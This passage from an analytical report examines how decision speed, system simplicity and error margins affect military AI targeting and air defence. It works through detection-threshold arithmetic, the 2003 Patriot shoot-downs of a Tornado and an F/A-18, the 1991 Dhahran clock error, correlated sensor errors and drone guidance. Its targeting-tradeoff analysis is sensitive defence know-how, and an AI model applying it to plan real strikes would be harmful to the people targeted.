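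The formula also assumes the choice is now or never. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward of uncertain value that may disappear while the observer is still collecting evidence. At the last moment, the observer should take the reward if its expected value is at least zero, which is the same rule as above. Before that, waiting may be better even when *p* is over the threshold.

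Suppose *p* is 0.92 and *C* is nine times *B*. Striking now is worth 0.92 × *B* − 0.08 × 9 × *B*, or 0.20 × *B*. Suppose also that one more look would remove all doubt, and that the target has a 90% chance of still being there. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.92 × *B*, or 0.83 × *B*, about four times as much. Striking now is better only if the target's chance of staying is below about 22%. The assumption that one more look would remove all doubt is generous, and waiting is worth less if some doubt remains. Still, a score above the threshold is a poor reason to strike immediately when the target is likely to stay.

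### Rare targets

So far, half of the objects have been real targets. Precision drops when targets are rare, as the earlier drone example showed, and taking fewer looks lowers it further.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 objects are real targets and the commander sets the threshold to keep recall at 90%. With the same sensor as before, 13 looks at each object give a false-positive rate of 1%, and taking a third fewer looks raises it to 5%.

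| | 13 looks per object | 8 or 9 looks per object |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Real targets nominated | 180 | 180 |
| Non-targets nominated | 98 | 490 |
| Precision | 65% | 27% |

Cutting the decision time by a third multiplies the number of wrong nominations by five, so that most nominations are wrong. Before anyone looks, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 49. A nomination multiplies those odds by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is 90 in the slower case and 18 in the faster one. Neither ratio is high enough to make nine out of ten nominations correct. That would require a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which takes about 17 looks.

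Patriot air-defence crews faced this problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a US Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. That is roughly one mistake for every 20,000 sorties, though not every sortie passed within range of a battery. An error rate of 0.005% would look excellent in a test report, but over 41,000 sorties it meant that crews shot down two friendly aircraft in a period with only nine missile attacks.

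The army had sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have justified fast automatic operation. Instead, there were few attacks and many allied aircraft. The army later changed its rules so that crews engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode but usually leave ballistic missiles to the automatic mode. It accepted slower decisions where friendly aircraft are common and more likely to be mistaken for the threat.

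### Error rate and total errors

Speed also changes how many decisions a force makes. Suppose a targeting staff produces 50 nominations a day, of which 10% are wrong, making 5 errors a day. With new software it produces 500 a day, of which 4% are wrong, making 20 errors a day. The error rate has fallen by more than half while the number of errors has quadrupled, so the army and a critic could truthfully report opposite trends.

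Total errors equal the number of nominations multiplied by the error rate, so when the number of nominations rises, errors fall only if the error rate drops by a larger factor. With ten times as many nominations, the new software would need an error rate below 1% to make fewer errors than the old process.

Which figure matters more depends on what the force does with its extra capacity. The new software finds 480 correct targets in a day. The old process would have needed almost 11 days to find as many and would have made about 53 errors. If the campaign stops at 480 correct targets, the software has prevented more than 30 errors. If the staff continue at the new pace for the same 11 days, they make more than 200 errors.

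Longer lists also tend to include less important targets. The NZ Herald reports the view that automation made it easier for the Israeli army to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants. When the benefit of a strike halves, the threshold in the example should rise from 0.90 to 0.95. A staff that applies one threshold to the whole list therefore accepts too much risk when striking the least important targets.

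Commanders can make this worse by rewarding output. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) describes a measure from research on human and animal choice, which divides the probability of a correct decision by the time it takes, including the delay before the next one. If moving on to the next object takes as long as five looks, an operator makes the most correct decisions per hour by taking one look at each object and being wrong 31% of the time. If a correct decision instead earns one point and an error loses nine, the operator does best with about 16 looks at each object and is wrong 2.3% of the time. The US Army's goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour could lead to either way of working, depending on how the army scores mistakes.

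Public figures on real systems rarely allow this calculation. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into software that the Israeli army used to list suspected militants in Gaza. According to his anonymous sources, the army knew that about 10% of the listings were errors. One source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 names an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong if the check caught no errors. How many it catches depends on what reviewers can do in 20 seconds. The number of people affected by errors also depends on the length of the list and how many of the people on it the army attacked.

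### When more looks do not help

All of these calculations assume that the errors in different looks are independent, but in war different looks often share the same error. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the noise is common to every look and the rest is independent. Averaging *n* looks shrinks only the independent part, so the variance of the average is ¼ + ¾/*n*.

| Looks | Error if looks are independent | Error if a quarter of the variance is shared |
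|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 22% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 16 | 2.3% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 16% |

However many of these looks are taken, they are no more accurate than four independent ones. Cutting them from 16 to 4 therefore reduces accuracy much less than it would if they were independent, which favours a faster decision. But software that treats the 16 looks as independent will report an error rate of 2.3% when the real rate is 18%, and an officer who relies on it will strike far too readily.

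The simplest cause of a shared error is an outdated database entry. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, ten analysts who consult it will all get the same wrong answer. Searching the database again would only repeat the error, so a second check needs a new source, such as a recent photograph of the building. An out-of-date record is one reported explanation for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

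Deception also creates shared errors, because a good decoy looks real in every image of the type it was designed for. The ICRC warns that adversaries may behave in ways that quickly make training data obsolete. A recogniser's error rate can then rise above the rate measured in testing, in all copies at once.

Training data can have the same effect even when no enemy is involved. In the submarine example, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB found from the highlighted view that the whaling boat got an ambiguous score partly because the recognition software treated its harpoon as a sign of a military vessel. The harpoon appears in every frame, so checking a hundred frames would repeat the error. A second model trained on the same ships might well repeat it too. The officer avoided the error because he recognised the harpoon.

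Faster systems can remove independent checks without anyone deciding to remove them. The ICRC describes how decision-support software merges several steps that used to involve people into one output that the user can only approve or reject. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that such recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. If four people used to examine four kinds of evidence and one person now approves a combined score, the force has lost separate chances to catch an error as well as three people's time.

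An independent check might have helped prevent both Patriot shoot-downs. The battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio also failed, either in the aircraft or at the battery. More time to study the same radar track might have changed little, but either the wider picture or a working identification system could have stopped the launch. In the F/A-18 case, a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses found that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

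A display could help by showing how many separate sources a score rests on and how old each one is. An operator who sees that five reports all come from one intercepted phone call knows to look for other evidence. Similarly, according to the foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College Press study, systems should expose uncertainty and encourage critical inquiry, and replacing military judgement with faster computation won't bring a decision advantage.

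### When speed prevents errors

Information also goes out of date while people are checking it. A launcher drives off and a bus parks in its place, or a family returns to a house that was empty an hour ago. A slow decision can then be wrong even though every check was correct at the time.

The model can include errors caused by delay. Suppose analysts have many independent records of an object, all collected at the same moment, and need a minute to study each. Suppose also that in each minute there is a 1% chance that the situation on the ground changes and makes a strike wrong. With 4 records, the combined chance of error is 19%, mostly because the analysts know too little. With 10 records, it falls to its lowest value, just under 15%. With 25 records, it rises to 23%, nearly all of it due to the delay.

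Now suppose software reads each record in six seconds. The best number of records to read rises to about 25, which takes two and a half minutes, and the chance of error drops to 3%. The best argument for fast targeting software is that it lets a force read more records and still strike before the information is out of date. If the force instead saves time by reading fewer records, its information is fresher but it knows less about the target.

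There is some evidence that slowness has been a problem. Beckett, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, concludes that the deliberate targeting cycle lagged behind the pace of fighting in Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State. This lag means that planners were working with information that could go out of date before they finished. It doesn't prove that strikes hit the wrong people, since a force can also respond to old information by cancelling a strike.

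Supporters of AI tools claim gains in both speed and accuracy. Army colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps, said AI had cut the time needed for one decision in a simulated fight from as much as five hours to one hour and improved accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The claim is plausible if the software read the same evidence faster. But like the corps's staffing figures, it comes from an exercise, and without error rates outsiders can't judge how much accuracy improved.

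Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how software might add checks that people currently have no time for. Reports that mention civilians are often free text, and there are too many for staff to read at the speed of the targeting cycle. Palantir has demonstrated a tool that scans such material for signs of civilians near a target. The evidence is a supplier's demonstration, which shows that the tool can search the text but not how often it misses civilians. Faster searching could still reduce errors, provided staff spend the saved time on the warnings and not on more targets.

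The ICRC accepts that quicker analysis may help to protect civilians, but it also cites "tactical patience", the practice of slowing down to reduce civilian casualties, which a US Army guide recommended in 2016. Analysts can do both by going through stored records quickly and then watching the target live for as long as they safely can. Live observation lets them see changes since the records were made, such as a bus arriving.

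How long a crew can watch a possible threat depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, suggests letting uncrewed systems take more of the risk by waiting or moving closer until it is clear whether a threat is real. A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, whereas losing a drone costs money. Replacing the crew with equipment that the force can afford to lose therefore gives the people in charge more time to decide, even if the missile is just as fast.

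## Does making a system simpler make it more reliable?

A force that can't give its crews more time can try to give them a simpler system, which has fewer parts that can fail and which engineers can test more thoroughly. But a simple design can also leave out something the task requires. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado partly because the battery's computer used a very broad rule for recognising one type of missile.

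### The case for simplicity

Suppose a system has to complete ten steps to hit a target, and each step works 99% of the time. If failures are independent, all ten steps work 90% of the time (0.99^10). If each step works only 97% of the time, that figure drops to 74%. Cutting the number of steps to five would raise it to 86%, and so would keeping all ten steps and making each work 98.5% of the time. Removing half the steps therefore improves reliability about as much as halving the failure rate of every step.

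The calculation overestimates the number of failed missions when steps share a cause of failure, such as a flat battery, because several steps then fail on the same mission rather than on separate ones. It also leaves out the failures a step can prevent. A step that checks an earlier one adds a part that can fail, but it may prevent more failures than it causes.

Simple systems are also easier to test. A rule with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible combinations, and a tester can try them all. A ten-by-ten-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has more than 10^240 possible combinations. Testers of image recognition can therefore try only a sample, and they may miss one that causes a failure. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, makes a similar comparison between refrigerators. An ordinary refrigerator fails in a few physical ways, such as a puncture that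 leaks gas, whereas a "smart" one might stop controlling its temperature because the owner forgot to connect it to the new wi-fi.

Low cost can make up for low reliability. If ten simple drones cost as much as one sophisticated drone, and each simple drone hits its target 30% of the time, the chance that at least one hits is 97%. That is better than a sophisticated drone with a hit rate of 90%, provided that one jammer doesn't stop all ten. But if every drone has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong thing, sending ten instead of one also raises the chance of at least one such mistake from 2% to 18%.

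The argument about training is weaker, because a system can be easy to operate but hard to supervise. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot and calls the idea that more automation requires less expertise a myth. Operators have less to do from moment to moment, but they need to understand the system well enough to know when it is wrong.

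A setting that looks simpler can be more dangerous, as it was on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. The ship's commander could not understand some of the navigation system's automated functions, so he got used to running it in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards and let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. In August 2017 the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* reports that when the Navy surveyed its crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. A physical throttle is simple in a more useful way, because a sailor can feel its position.

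### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Tornado was the second of two Royal Air Force aircraft returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly towards them. They sent an identification query by radio and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

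The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The broad rule needed no new settings for each war and would have caught a missile that Iraq had bought in secret, but it had a higher false-positive rate. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a more careful approach on US warships with the Aegis combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour that the captain can activate. This adds work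 and creates more settings to get wrong, but the rules fit the place where the ship will use them.

A working identification system would have saved the Tornado even under the broad rule. Such a system sends a coded query, and friendly aircraft answer automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, possibly because it had no direct link to its headquarters. The Tornado's equipment had passed a ground check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and the cockpit did not show the crew every such failure. A power failure might also have disabled Mode 1, so the missing codes may have mattered less than they appear to.

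The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, longer than the minute the crew had to decide.

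The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and firing doctrine, identification procedures, and the battery's isolation from other units. The two accounts are compatible, but the British one is more useful to a designer. Transponders will sometimes fail, so an air-defence system that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility needs another way to identify friendly aircraft.

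### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby as an added safeguard. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April a Patriot unit working under this arrangement shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

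Accounts of how this happened do not fully agree. In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Central Command's summary didn't explain why the operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

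Hawley, who worked on the Army's own assessment of the accidents, writes that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If he is right, nobody decided to fire in the ordinary sense, which is hard to reconcile with Central Command's account and with the Center for Naval Analyses' finding that an operator approved the system's recommendation. Hawley was writing 14 years later, but his account explains the false missile track, which Central Command's does not.

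The Patriot's automatic mode was simple to use because operators had few chances to influence an engagement without stopping it altogether. Hawley considers this the mode's main problem. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been a target, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use it. Confidence grew after the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

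The same automation did well against ballistic missiles, the threat it suited. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says Patriots destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged in 2003. The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight successes and one probable success. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* reports three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, because it includes a case where a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar's battery.

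After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. The Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more at them.

### When two detectors must agree

The second battery's report should have made a mistake less likely. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the system nominates an object only if both mark it as a target. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, while recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Designers can avoid the loss of recall by adding a third detector and requiring only two of the three to agree.

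As with repeated looks, the benefit shrinks when the detectors make the same mistakes. In the right-hand half of this table, all the detectors give the same answer, right or wrong, in half of the cases and answer independently in the rest.

| | False-positive rate, independent | Recall, independent | False-positive rate, half shared | Recall, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
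| Both of two must agree | 0.25% | 81% | 2.6% | 85.5% |
| Either of two is enough | 9.75% | 99% | 7.4% | 94.5% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.7% | 97% | 2.9% | 94% |

Requiring two independent detectors to agree cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of 20, but if they share half of their answers, it only about halves the rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are real targets. A single detector has a precision of 15%. Requiring two independent detectors to agree raises precision to 77%, but only to 25% if they share half of their answers.

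In the F/A-18 case, the two batteries and the command centre each reported a missile. If each source had the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate, and there were nine missiles for every 41,000 friendly sorties, three independent reports would make it 56% likely that the track was a missile. If all three reports came from one shared error, they were no stronger evidence than a single report, and the probability was about 0.4%. These rates are invented and sorties are only a rough stand-in for radar tracks, but even three independent reports would have justified much less confidence than the operators felt.

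Feldman and colleagues point out that there is often one "best" model for a given set of data, and that developers who all adapt it create a single point of failure. Adaptation usually changes only a small part of the network, so a weakness that an enemy finds in the public version would probably remain in the military one. They recommend developing different models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly. This makes the system more complicated and expensive. Pairing two kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar, is a more dependable way to ensure that their errors differ, because smoke or a painted decoy can defeat the camera without affecting the radar.

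### Perrow's normal accidents

The standby rule was an extra safeguard, but it contributed to the second shoot-down because the director didn't realise that the order to make launchers ready had become an order to fire. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems produce accidents like this however careful people are. These "normal accidents", as he called them, occur in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't easily foresee or observe. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene.

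Such systems need two kinds of control that conflict. They need central authority because they are tightly coupled, so a small fault can grow into a disaster within minutes. But they are also complex, so decisions need to be made by the people closest to the equipment, who understand what it is doing. *Machine Failing* gives the example of a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered US missile-warning computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. The United States began preparing to retaliate against a nonexistent Soviet attack.

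According to Perrow's theory, a safeguard can make a system less safe if it creates new interactions, which is a strong argument for simplicity. But coupling matters as much as the number of parts. A rule that made crews wait another 30 seconds before firing on a suspected anti-radiation missile would have added a step, but it might have given the computer time to reclassify the Tornado. If the missile had been real, however, a crew that waited might have been killed.

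Hawley calls both Patriot shoot-downs normal accidents. *Machine Failing* agrees about the F/A-18, because the false tracks caused by neighbouring radars were hard to predict, but argues that the loss of the Tornado was more preventable. The evidence supports that distinction. The Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Testers had also found that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in training. The Defense Science Board wrote that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises and that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it. Engineers also had a correction ready for the clock error that let an Iraqi missile through in 1991. Calling such failures inevitable understates the responsibility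 of the people who left known faults unrepaired.

A rival view is that some organisations run complex, dangerous equipment safely for years. Hawley's examples are nuclear submarines, aircraft-carrier decks and air traffic control, where staff stay wary and learn from small failures. He doesn't count Patriot units among these organisations, partly because the Army moves operators to other jobs before they become proficient.

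*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how armed forces buy software. Contractors usually settle the requirements first, and operators try the product last, when changes are expensive. Its counterexample is the flight-planning software that the US Air Force unit Kessel Run maintained during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The software began to fail when there were more flights than it could handle, but the developers worked with its users and made several repairs within 12 hours. The software was complex, but when a planning tool stops working for a few hours, people have time to fix it. A Patriot crew with one minute doesn't have time for repairs, so faults have to be found and fixed before the fighting starts.

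### Small computers on drones

Designers of small drones have to simplify because a more powerful computer weighs more and drains the battery faster, which shortens the flight. They can use a smaller neural network, compress the one they have, or give it images with fewer pixels.

Making an object detector smaller can make it less accurate. The software company Ultralytics publishes results for its YOLO11 family of civil detectors on a standard collection of everyday photographs. The largest version has 56.9 million weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and an average precision of 54.7%. The smallest has 2.6 million weights, about one twenty-second as many, and its average precision is 39.5%, about 15 percentage points lower.

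Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy only slightly. One method stores each weight as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one, which cuts the memory needed by three quarters. When Benoit Jacob and colleagues at Google tried this in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2018), the accuracy of a common image classifier fell from 76.4% to 74.9%.

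Simplifying a model can make it much less accurate on rare objects while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues removed many of the weights from image classifiers and found that overall accuracy changed little, while errors rose disproportionately on unusual and under-represented images. If overall accuracy drops by 1.5 percentage points and the drop falls entirely on a class that makes up 3% of the images, accuracy on that class drops by 50 points. For a military recogniser, that class might be ambulances, and a buyer who saw only the overall figure would not know how far accuracy on them had fallen.

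Low resolution discards information before the network processes the image. A seven-metre lorry a kilometre away is about 18 pixels long in an image 1,920 pixels wide, taken through a lens with a 40-degree field of view. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, the lorry is six pixels long, and no network can recover the details that distinguish it from a bus. The smaller image lets the computer process more frames per second, which helps it follow a moving object. The extra frames do little to help it identify the object, because consecutive frames share most of their errors.

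Last-stage guidance in Ukrainian drones, a form of "last-mile" autonomy, only has to follow an object that a pilot has marked on a video screen, without identifying it. A small computer can do this. The software replaces flying by hand over a jammed radio link, which is one of the least reliable steps in the process.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for one hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. Her figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI estimated in the same year that 20–40% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones reached their targets. From that baseline, guidance would improve the hit rate by a factor of two to four, compared with four to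 eight on Bondar's figures. The true gain probably varies a great deal with jamming and pilot skill.

Both estimates measure whether the drone reaches its target, and RUSI adds that most hits on armoured vehicles don't destroy them. Neither measures how often the pilot marked the wrong object. The software can't correct that mistake, and neither can the pilot once the link is lost. Last-stage guidance is good evidence that a simple system can do a narrow task reliably, but it provides little evidence about the reliability of software that chooses its own targets.

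### Simple displays

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile. The system displayed it because the aircraft's flight profile met very broad criteria and the aircraft did not answer an identification query. The symbol would have looked the same if the profile had matched one type of Iraqi missile and nothing else. A crew with one minute to decide needs a symbol it can read at a glance, but this one did not show how weak the evidence was.

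Colours have the same drawback. Suppose a display marks every track with a score above 50% in red. Of 100 red tracks, half have a score of 55% and half have a score of 99%, and the scores are well calibrated. An operator who sees only the colour has to treat them all alike, and engaging them all means about 23 mistakes. An operator who also sees the scores can engage the 50 tracks at 99%, with about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake, and recheck the rest. About 27 of the rest will be real threats, so this works only if there is time to recheck them.

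Even an accurate score doesn't show how well each sensor saw the object. A score of 70% may mean that every sensor had a mediocre view, or that one had a clear view and another had none. In the first case the operator should wait for the object to come closer, and in the second it makes more sense to find out what is wrong with the sensor that had none.

Showing everything, however, can leave operators too little time to think or lead them to ignore the display. An operator who needs two seconds to read each of 20 values has only 20 seconds left to think in a one-minute decision. The navigation display on the *McCain* was so densely packed that the crew ignored its alerts, according to *Machine Failing*. Operators of the same system told investigators that they regularly disregarded fault notifications because the displays were hard to interpret. An officer aboard the USS *Vincennes*, the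 American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, reportedly used his screen to stick notes on. More training doesn't fully solve this. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interfaces contribute to over-reliance on automation even among highly trained users such as pilots.

A display can instead stay simple and show more detail only when something is doubtful. Feldman and colleagues say that military systems must be able to indicate when they are operating with low confidence. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that its MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, lets users ask questions about its output in plain English. Asking questions suits an analyst with time better than a crew under attack, and an operator has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

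The Army now teaches Patriot trainees to query the system and confirm its classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. A warning that appears without a query would help most in those cases. A warning such as "Mode 1 codes not loaded" would have shown the crew facing the Tornado that they had asked the aircraft to identify itself in only one of two available ways.

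## How close to their reliability limits do military AI systems operate?

A crew that sees a warning about missing codes knows that something is wrong, but not how close the system is to failing. Outsiders can seldom work out that margin for AI either, because armed forces rarely publish error rates. The few public accuracy figures, most of them from before 2025, suggest that some recognition systems made far too many errors to be used for targeting when it snowed or the camera angle was unfamiliar. The margins of today's systems are mostly secret, but there are reasons to expect margins to shrink even as systems improve.

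### Why margins shrink

A more reliable system operates further from its limits only if people keep using it as before. Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, argues that they often don't. She is a software engineer who worked for the defence company Rebellion Defense, and her evidence comes from civilian technology. When companies automated the configuration of their servers, they made fewer typing mistakes and could build larger and faster networks. The remaining errors can spread through many subsystems of those networks almost instantly, and in November 2020 one such bug disabled a large part of the internet for several hours. Amazon's warehouse robots reduced accidents from moving goods, but they also set a pace that workers couldn't physically sustain. Some warehouses with robots had injury rates five times the industry average.

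People also stop guarding against failures that have become rare. Bellotti's example is the computer clock, which fails once or twice a decade, so programmers don't write a backup for it. Google deliberately caused faults in its internal services because its design teams had started to assume the services would never fail.

Safety researchers have described the same tendency more generally. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured work as bounded by financial failure, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from financial failure and staff push it away from an unbearable workload, so it drifts towards the accident boundary, which nobody can see clearly until they have crossed it. According to the "law of stretched systems", associated with David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, people use every improvement to raise the pace of work until the system is at full capacity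 again.

Bellotti suggests that armed forces set an "error budget", meaning the number of errors they can tolerate in a given period before the mission is in danger. Suppose a targeting staff can tolerate 5 wrong nominations a day. If its software makes 100 nominations a day and 2% are wrong, it produces 2 errors, which is 3 below the budget. If a new version halves the error rate and the staff responds by asking for 500 nominations a day, the software produces 5 errors and uses up the whole budget.

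The load on Maven has grown. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to send Ukraine 267 potential targets on its busiest day. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Manson also says that people are quietly losing the ability to cross-check the output.

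The law of stretched systems predicts this, but the figures measure only load. Without error rates, they don't show whether the margin shrank.

A force that got better software but kept its old tempo would be evidence against the law, as would one whose total errors fell while its load rose. Commercial aviation comes close to the second case. Airlines fly many more flights than they did in the 1970s and have fewer fatal accidents, partly because regulators don't let them trade safety for speed. The US Army also accepted slower decisions against aircraft after the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003. The law is therefore better understood as a tendency that a strong outside authority or a bad enough accident can reverse.

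### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The battery's software was not AI, but it is a useful example because its reliability limit can be calculated.

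When the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next. It then processed radar echoes only from the area around that point, known as the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it.

To make the prediction, the computer needed the missile's velocity and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds using registers of 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After *t* hours the time was wrong by about

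0.00343 × *t* seconds.

GAO's figures for the gate's shift imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At that speed, the gate shifted almost 7 metres for every hour the system had been running.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

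Officials in the Army's Patriot office told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a shift of 20% after 8 hours, or 2.5% an hour, which puts the limit at 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, five times the limit.

The margin had been much larger in the Patriot's intended role. Engineers expected the system to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours. For a target at that speed, the gate would shift by about 2.3 metres an hour, or only 9 metres after four hours. In Saudi Arabia, the Army used up the margin by leaving the system running for days and using it against targets about three times as fast.

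The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when the Israelis passed on data from recorders they had connected to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that one might shut the system down. The Patriot office released a software correction on 16 February, but nobody used the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February the office warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

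Switching the system off and on reset the clock and took no more than 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have taken the crew less than five minutes a day, but they needed someone to tell them how often to restart. No formula gives the equivalent limit for a neural network. Its errors depend mainly on how unfamiliar the images are, so testers have to estimate the limit from trials.

### Measured accuracy of recognition systems

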